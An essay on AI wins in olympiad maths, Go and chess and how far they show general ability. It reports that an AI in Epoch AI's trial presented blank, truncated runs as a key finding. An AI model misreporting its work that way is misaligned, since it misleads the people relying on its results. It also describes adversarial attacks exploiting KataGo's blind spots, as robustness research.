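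Cline, a maker of AI coding software, tested eight models to find the cheapest way to win a gold medal, and reported the results in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 points for $3.23, and Claude Fable 5 scored 41 for $17.20. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much cheaper model with public weights, scored 30 for 12 cents. A year earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 13 in MathArena's test at a cost of about $108.

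The 12-cent gold is much less certain than it sounds. Cline ran several attempts and kept the best score on each problem, but the price covers only the best run. Nine of the 30 points are partial credit on three problems the model did not finish. Human graders award partial credit sparingly, and NVIDIA's results show that AI graders can be too generous with it. Its internal judges and a separate jury of models from three other companies both gave its contest proofs about 32 points, two more than the official graders, with the whole difference coming from the third and sixth problems. Correcting an error of the same size would lower DeepSeek's score from 30 to 28, which was worth silver.

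More votes do not prevent this kind of error if the judges all miss the same flaw. On a separate set of 30 practice problems, NVIDIA's strict panel accepted 25 proofs. The outside jury gave 23 of them full marks and found a small slip in another. The last was wrong, as an explicit counterexample shows, but it had received full marks in all 16 of the panel's judgments and in eight more from the third version of the model. Moshkov and colleagues found that no rule for combining those 24 votes would have caught it.

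Results for the same model also vary with the test. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 35 in Cline's runs and 42 in Deedy Das's. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) also reports full marks for Kimi K3, using a scaffold that makes it review and revise its work. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) measured the effect of a scaffold more directly by giving the same models the same problems with and without one. GLM 5.2 rose from 20.7 points in its maker's coding software, below gold, to 32.0 with AutoFyn, above gold. Cline's runs gave GLM 5.2 a score of 21, so two outside groups agree closely on how it performs with less help.

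The report's weaker models failed the third problem in all 18 of their runs, with or without the AutoFyn scaffold, while Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems either way. NVIDIA's system also scored only one point on the third problem. A scaffold seems to help a model much more with problems it can nearly solve alone than with others.

None of these tests reran the two 2025 models, so we still don't know how often they would have earned gold. But the broader claim, that language models can write complete proofs for most of an olympiad's problems, has been well replicated. Several developers reached at least gold level on new problems, and outsiders obtained similar scores with publicly available models. The leading models also solved the hardest problems of 2026, whereas both gold-medal models had failed on the hardest one of 2025. The official marks and the human experts' marks for Opus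 5 do not depend on AI graders.

### Move 78

Unlike an olympiad problem, which is fixed, a Go opponent can keep trying different kinds of positions until one causes trouble. Lee Sedol found such a position in his fourth game against AlphaGo.

AlphaGo played Black and seemed to be ahead, with a large area in the centre. On move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones there. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo's network for proposing moves had put the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. The network also directed the search, which spent little time on moves with such low probabilities, so the program had hardly examined what would follow.

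Demis Hassabis explained during the game that AlphaGo went wrong with its next move. Its estimated chance of winning stayed at about 70% until it collapsed around move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that the professional commentators found senseless. A program that maximises its estimated chance of winning can behave like this when every option looks bad, because the move with the best remaining chance is often a crude threat that works only if the opponent forgets to answer it. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

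Lee's wedge worked because AlphaGo misjudged the position. Later analysis suggested that Black had a good reply, so the move did not force a win. The loss shows that the 2016 program had at least one serious blind spot and that a great player could reach it in a normal game, but not how common such positions were. Lee did not reach another in the fifth game.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

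Other researchers later searched systematically for blind spots in KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu first released in 2019. KataGo was developed without DeepMind, but it learns mainly from games against itself, much as AlphaGo Zero did. With enough search, it plays well above the level of any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from what worked. It could also run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took a small fraction of the computation used to train KataGo.

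Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while a few of the adversary's hopeless stones were still on the board. A game ends once both sides pass. Human players would then agree to remove such stones, but the rules used for computer games counted them, and KataGo lost on points. Many Go players dismissed this as a scoring technicality. They had a point, since KataGo's mistake was about the rules it was playing under, not the position.

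The researchers then blocked that trick and trained a new adversary, which found a real weakness in KataGo's play. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary set up a small group and let KataGo surround it with a closed ring of stones, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and lost dozens of stones at once.

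This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at settings that made it stronger than any human player. The adversary otherwise played poorly, and amateurs could easily beat it. Since KataGo beats amateurs, the three form a cycle that no set of Elo ratings can represent. Ratings work badly when one player has a strategy that is effective against a particular opponent, because they measure general strength.

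People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server, without a computer's help during play. That puts his true win rate against it at 68% or more. The trick also worked against other programs, including ELF OpenGo, which had gone 20–0 against professionals. The adversary won only a few per cent of its games against these programs because it had trained only against KataGo, but a person who understood the trick could adapt it.

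ELF OpenGo therefore replicated the earlier success against professionals but was not robust to this strange kind of position. Its professional opponents had no reason to build one, because a competent human would see the danger and save the ring.

### Defences that did not hold

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with ring-shaped groups to its training, and the new versions beat the original adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether this and two other defences would withstand a new adversary trained against the improved program.

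| Defence | What it changed | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions | Examples of the known attack | 91% |
| Repeated attack and defence | Several rounds of training against fresh adversaries | 81% |
| A different kind of network | A transformer, the design behind language models, in place of the usual one | 78% |

All three failed. One explanation for the flaw was that KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points of the board and fails to track a group that loops back on itself. The third attempt used a transformer, which can connect distant points directly, but it had much the same weakness, so the usual network design cannot be the whole explanation.

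Most of the successful new attacks were still variations on the ring, although one relied on the rule against repeating a position. The defended programs had learned to handle the examples they had seen but not the general principle, which an average club player can grasp. Go should be an easy case for a defender, since the rules are fixed and training games take little effort to produce.

These numbers can be read more favourably, because finding each new attack took a great deal of computation and unlimited practice against a fixed program, which no human challenger has in a match. Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games will hardly ever see a ring attack, so the figure that matters for that use is its average strength. The win rates in the table matter when someone has both the means and a reason to look for a weakness.

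### What KataGo's losses mean for 2016

The attacks were discovered six years after AlphaGo won four games against Lee in ordinary play, and they do not change who was stronger in that match. The match still shows that a program can beat a top professional at Go. It also still supports an estimate of AlphaGo's strength, as long as the estimate is limited to play against professionals playing normal Go.

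No one knows whether the ring attack would have worked on AlphaGo, because DeepMind never released the program. It quite likely would have, since several later programs that learned in a similar way shared the flaw. But the 2016 version had also learned from human games and judged positions partly by playing them out to the end, so it may have detected such dangers better, or had different weaknesses instead. Its collapse after move 78 came from a complicated fight in the centre and was probably unrelated to rings.

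Pelrine, a far weaker player than Lee, beat a program on even terms that was probably far stronger than the one Lee had faced. His win disproved the claim that no human could ever do so, which had seemed safe after the matches in Seoul and Wuzhen. Lee had called AI "an entity that cannot be defeated" when he retired in 2019.

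## What each win showed about wider abilities

A program can beat every professional at Go and still be useless for anything else. The last of the five premises is about generality, which is how far success at the contest task carries over to other tasks. The premise is that skill at the contest indicates a wider ability, because people who have the skill usually have the ability too.

### Abilities that go together in people

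People who are good at one intellectual skill tend to be good at others. Psychologists measure this tendency as a correlation, which is 0 when two abilities are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together. Suppose contest mathematics has a correlation of 0.5 with another intellectual skill. Students four standard deviations above average in contest mathematics would then average two above in the other skill, ahead of about 98% of people. Even a moderate correlation therefore makes an olympiad medallist likely to do well at many other kinds of work.

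Skill at olympiad problems correlates with wider abilities in people because they can only get good at the problems by using memory, concentration and abstract reasoning that also serve them elsewhere. Engineers can build the contest skill directly, as they did for arithmetic with the pocket calculator. A correlation measured in people therefore does not apply to a machine.

It can be reasonable to infer wider abilities from a win if the system's developers used methods that work on many tasks and did not tune them to the contest. Whatever produced the win can then probably be used for other work, but that remains a guess until someone tests the same system on tasks nobody prepared it for. Those tests show more when the tasks are very different from the contest, since a second contest much like the first adds little.

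### The 1997 debate on Deep Blue

IBM did not claim that Deep Blue was intelligent, and its website for the matches answered "no" to the question "Does Deep Blue use artificial intelligence?" Richard Korf, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (1997) that this answer was wrong. He wrote before the rematch was over, so his argument did not depend on who won.

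IBM seemed to equate AI with imitating human thought, which would exclude Deep Blue because no human examines 200 million positions per second. Korf replied that the field had always been broader than that. Deep Blue's main algorithm was minimax search. The program looks ahead along many lines of play, gives the position at the end of each an approximate score, and works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work. Once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies, because they cannot make the move any better. AI researchers of the 1950s had added the pruning and the approximate scoring largely to make computers play chess. Korf thought this technique deserved to be called AI as much as any other.

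Korf suspected that IBM was avoiding the label "AI" because it had a bad reputation, partly from almost continuous promises since about 1960 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM did give some credit to "expert systems", programs that apply rules gathered from specialists, and cited Deep Blue's stored openings as an example. Korf noted that these were just a table of moves.

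After Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996, Drew McDermott, who taught AI at Yale, wrongly told his students that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) agreed with the many commentators who denied that the machine was intelligent, but he disagreed with their usual reason, which was that it searched "blindly" and understood nothing.

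He objected that any explanation of intelligence must eventually break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. A single neuron, for example, understands nothing. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position with 10,000 others studied over the years. We call this insight because the right comparison just occurs to the player. If a computer made the same comparisons, we could watch it work through them one by one, and it would seem as unintelligent as Deep Blue.

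McDermott called Deep Blue only a "little bit" intelligent because it was so narrow. It could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, cared more about what science had gained. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is convenient to study. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

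McCarthy named three things human players do that programs would also need to do for problems harder than chess. People consider only a few promising moves. They reject a move because a similar one failed in a similar position. They also divide the board into parts, analyse each separately and then think about how the parts interact. Early chess programs had done the first, and one Soviet program had done the second, but programmers gave up both as computers became fast enough to manage without them. To illustrate the third, McCarthy imagined chess on an 8-by-32 board. He thought people would play it almost as well as the normal game, while programs of the time could not have searched it deeply.

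These three views are compatible. Korf was right that Deep Blue belonged to AI, but an AI technique can do only one thing. McDermott's point about narrowness means that Deep Blue's win was not evidence of general ability, and McCarthy's point explains why. The mental habits that help a person at chess also help with other problems, but the engineers had replaced those habits with computing power.

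### What Deep Blue's methods were good for

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu attributed Deep Blue's success to five main factors: its chips, its parallel processing, its database of grandmaster games, a complex formula for scoring positions, and "search extensions", which made the program look further ahead along certain lines. All except the parallel processing were specific to chess, or at least to similar games.

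Alpha-beta search works well when two players take turns, both can see the whole position, and a quick formula can estimate who is ahead. It therefore suits draughts and Othello as well as chess, and strong chess programs still use it. It worked poorly in Go, where a position can have up to 361 legal moves and nobody managed to write a good formula. It was even less useful for recognising speech or understanding text. IBM could put Deep Blue's supercomputer to other uses, but not its chess chips.

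The retrospective *What the History of AI Tells Us About its Future*, on the history site Bunk, describes how neural networks overtook Deep Blue's approach, but suggests that the approach may yet be vindicated. That suggestion has some merit, because AlphaGo also needed search to beat Lee Sedol.

AlphaGo is also a good test of McCarthy's list. He wrote that even computers would have to select promising moves in Go, and one of AlphaGo's networks did that. He also thought it absolutely necessary to divide the board into parts, but no component of AlphaGo did this explicitly. Its networks may have learned to do something similar. If so, the ring attacks on KataGo suggest that such networks have gaps in what they learn about groups of stones.

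### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero and beyond

The version of AlphaGo that played in Seoul in March 2016 relied on a good deal of knowledge specific to Go. It had learned from human games, and DeepMind's programmers had chosen some of its inputs by hand, such as whether a stone could escape from a ladder, a common capturing sequence. At the time, it was reasonable to hope that the approach would work beyond Go, but there was little proof.

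AlphaZero provided the proof 21 months later. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes how one learning procedure was given the rules of each game but no human games. It overtook Stockfish, then a leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of Google's chips. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

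AlphaZero's score against Stockfish implies a lead of about 52 rating points, close to the 58 implied by Deep Blue's result against Kasparov. But AlphaZero's match had 1,000 games rather than six, so its 95% interval is narrow, from about 44 to 60 points. AlphaZero also examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so it was much closer to the selective chess that McCarthy had asked for.

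DeepMind went on adapting the approach to new tasks:

| System | Task | What it kept | What DeepMind changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2017) | Go, chess and shogi | Networks that guide a search, and learning from self-play | One procedure for all three games |
| MuZero (2019) | The same games and 57 Atari video games | Networks and search | The program learned to predict the effects of its own moves |
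| AlphaTensor (2022) | Faster ways of multiplying matrices | Networks and search | Researchers recast the problem as a game for one player |
| AlphaProof (2024) | Olympiad problems | AlphaZero's learning procedure | A language model proposed steps of proofs, and Lean checked them |

This is good evidence that the method was general, but not that any trained system was. DeepMind trained separate networks for each game, starting from random play, and the network that had mastered chess could not play Go. The AlphaGo that beat Lee would have needed retraining even for the smaller boards that beginners use. A human Go champion who takes up chess already has habits of planning and concentration, while AlphaZero's chess network started without anything similar.

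The method also needed clear rules, an unambiguous score, and practice attempts that were easy to repeat millions of times. Board games and proofs in Lean meet these conditions, but running a company or nursing a patient does not. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned mostly from shapes that laboratories had already measured, without playing against itself or searching through moves. People sometimes count it among AlphaGo's descendants, but the AlphaGo project mainly contributed people, money and confidence.

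News coverage in 2016 credited AlphaGo with "intuitive" thought and wide real-world uses. It was partly right about the uses, although AlphaGo itself could only play Go. The uses that followed took several years, and each needed a new system.

### OpenAI's claim of a general-purpose model

Unlike the earlier winners, the 2025 olympiad models are language models, which can attempt almost any task that someone can put into words. OpenAI made this generality the main point of its announcement. Alexander Wei wrote that the company had achieved its olympiad result through advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning (training by reward) and test-time compute, not through a narrow, task-specific method.

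There was some evidence of wider ability, since OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad model, unchanged, was mainly responsible for the company's gold-level score at the informatics olympiad. Neither Deep Blue nor AlphaGo ever showed this kind of transfer by an already trained system. But the informatics olympiad is also a timed contest for gifted teenagers, with definite answers. OpenAI did not release the model at the time, so outsiders could not test it on less similar tasks.

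Google DeepMind had a weaker claim to generality because it had given its model extra training and hints. Later results make OpenAI's account easier to believe. In 2026 Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic sells for general use, solved all six olympiad problems without tools or a scaffold, so the task evidently does not require a specialised system.

### Olympiad medals and research

It was harder to tell whether the gold medals had anything to do with research. Kevin Buzzard recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with his own olympiad gold, he could not help the research mathematicians there. Emily Riehl also doubted that success on school-level problems revealed much about research, as did Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis.

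An olympiad problem has a fairly short solution that uses only school-level mathematics, and somebody already knows it. A researcher may need years to learn the background of a problem, and often cannot be sure that the statement is true or that current methods can prove it. Researchers also have to choose a worthwhile question, which is a large part of the job, whereas olympiad organisers choose the problems for the contestants.

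At least a third of Fields medallists had won IMO medals, but inferring later greatness from an IMO medal requires knowing what share of IMO medallists become great mathematicians. About half the contestants get a medal each year, or around 1,200 medals over four years. In the same period, the International Mathematical Union awards at most four Fields Medals. Many IMO medallists meet the much lower standard of ordinary good research, but they do so after another decade of study.

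Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, told Reuters in July 2025 that AI was less than a year away from helping mathematicians solve open research problems.

### Research mathematics by AI in 2026

Jung's forecast came true about two months before its deadline. In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. This was the first in the run of results that De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

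On 8 September, OpenAI announced that a model had settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof shows that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds at some points. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had certified the proof in Lean, which all but guarantees that it is correct. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent, much like the time machine in Tao's altered olympiad.

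The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI started working on the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this. The blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), on Computational Complexity, traces Buckmaster and Alpöge's own work to a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The dispute affects how much of the achievement was the model's, though not whether the proof is correct, because choosing an approach can be most of the difficulty in research.

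In October OpenAI released 377 further results, most of them from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). This was much stronger evidence of independent ability than any one famous theorem, because there were so many results and people contributed so little to each. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems. No human had solved these problems, and the model made headway on roughly one in eleven.

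The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) described how Claude attempted it at a staff member's request and failed, but improved a longstanding result on a related question. By mid-October, an AI had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts had worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

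On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs checked the logic. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without an error.

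The uncertainty about graders in 2025 does not apply to a proof checked in this way, but the work was not done under exam conditions. Torres cites a Quanta report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof shows what a strong number theorist and Claude could do together. How far Claude would have got alone is unknown, and its failure in August is only weak evidence, since the model or the approach may have changed in the meantime.

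### A proof that nobody can explain yet

*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to Move 37, the AlphaGo move in the second game in Seoul that commentators first took for a mistake. Both surprised experts, but professionals could soon explain the purpose of Move 37. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", a comment McBurnett also quotes.

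De Toffoli and Duede go further, arguing that a proof has to be something people can share, follow and gain insight from, so code nobody understands does not count as one. Their definition fits what mathematicians value in a proof, but it is hard to accept as a reason to doubt the theorem. Mathematicians had derived hundreds of results by assuming that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and those results now stand.

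Their argument is stronger on the question of what the system can do. Until 2026, anyone able to prove a great theorem could also explain the proof to colleagues, since the author had to understand it to find it. For now, a system can prove such a theorem without being able to explain the proof. Assuming that Claude can do everything a human author of the same proof could repeats the old mistake about chess champions at a much higher level.

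AI's ability in contest mathematics has carried over to some of the work that surrounds a proof. Since 2024, Buzzard had been leading a project to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which he expected to take years. Anthropic reports that Claude formalized it in 11 days, largely on its own, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard called this an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement".

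### A sound argument and a wrong expectation

The sceptics of 2025 were right that five proofs of school-level problems, on an unusually easy paper, could not show that a model could do research. The successes of 2026 do not change that, because other models achieved them, mostly with far more computation or with expert guidance. Nobody has shown that the gold-medal models of July 2025 could have solved a major open problem.

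Anyone who went on to expect that AI was many years from doing research was badly wrong, since the Navier–Stokes proof came only 14 months after the gold medals. The doubts did not imply that forecast, because a result can show little about research whether AI is one year or thirty years from doing it. But many readers will have taken the doubts as a prediction, because people easily go from thinking the evidence for a claim is weak to believing the claim is false.

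With hindsight, Buzzard's recollection about Cambridge can also be read as supporting the opposing view. Medallists are no use to researchers at 18, but quite a few are ten years later. For a model, the closest equivalent to that development is its successors, and the companies trained several generations of them in a little over a year.

Jung was right, but he may have had better evidence than the medals. He was a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind and could have seen work that the public had not, so his correct forecast gives others little reason to draw the same conclusion from the score alone.

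### The medal or the trend

Someone trying in July 2025 to predict the next eighteen months had two kinds of evidence, the medals and the speed at which the models had been improving. The medals were weak evidence, because models would probably have reached the gold-medal score of 35 points whether they were about to stall at contest mathematics or advance to research. If gold was 60% likely in the first case and 90% likely in the second, someone who had given the second case a 20% chance should have raised it only to 27%.

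The pace of improvement was better evidence of whether rapid progress or a stall lay ahead. Google went from days per problem in 2024 to 4.5-hour sessions in 2025, and language models went from poor results at the American olympiad in March 2025 to gold in July. If improvement that fast was four times as likely with rapid progress ahead as with a stall, the same 20% estimate for rapid progress should have risen to 50%. These numbers are only illustrations, and the medals were themselves part of the trend, but the medals mattered mainly because they came so soon.

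Wei's announcement contained a version of this argument. He ranked four mathematics tests by how long a top human needs for one problem: about 0.1 minutes for primary-school sums, 1 and 10 minutes for the next two tests, and 100 minutes for the olympiad. OpenAI's models had become good at the 10-minute test, an American qualifying exam called AIME, roughly ten months before the olympiad. If that time had kept growing tenfold every ten months, the models would have reached problems that take a top human about 40 hours by September 2026. Navier–Stokes had resisted experts for decades, so even this trend underestimated what happened, though it came closer than the medals did.

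In chess, too, a trend was a better guide than a single result. After one match in 1996, McDermott expected a wait of many years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had extended the steady rise in chess programs' ratings and predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998. But trends can stop without warning, and two cases in which a trend continued are not enough to establish a rule.

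### Where mathematical skill did not carry over

By autumn 2026 the leading models were far beyond olympiad level in mathematics, so they are a good test of what wider abilities come with such skill. Epoch AI tested models on its own work in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). It gave them tasks that its staff do regularly, including planning research and designing graphics, and marked the results as it would mark an employee's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and every piece of work would have gone back for correction.

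In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra allowed them too little text to finish their answers, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A person with that much mathematical talent might make the first mistake, but would probably notice it on seeing that a fifth of the answers were blank. Hong and colleagues found that the models they tested did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that called for judgement.

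*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. None of the six met the employee standard.

The strongest model at mathematics was not the strongest at every technical subject. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The differences are small, though, and the same few models lead on both. Language models that are strong in one area tend to be strong in others, which was much less true of Deep Blue or AlphaGo.

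The design of Epoch AI's trial also makes the models look worse. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once models master them, the models will always fail most of what remains. The tasks also come from a single employer, whose staff set the standard.

Mollick (2026) reached a similar judgement in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, after using Fable 5.2 before its release. He took artificial general intelligence to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thought Fable 5.2 almost met this definition, but was still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He added that the gaps had become harder to describe because they no longer consisted of simple errors.
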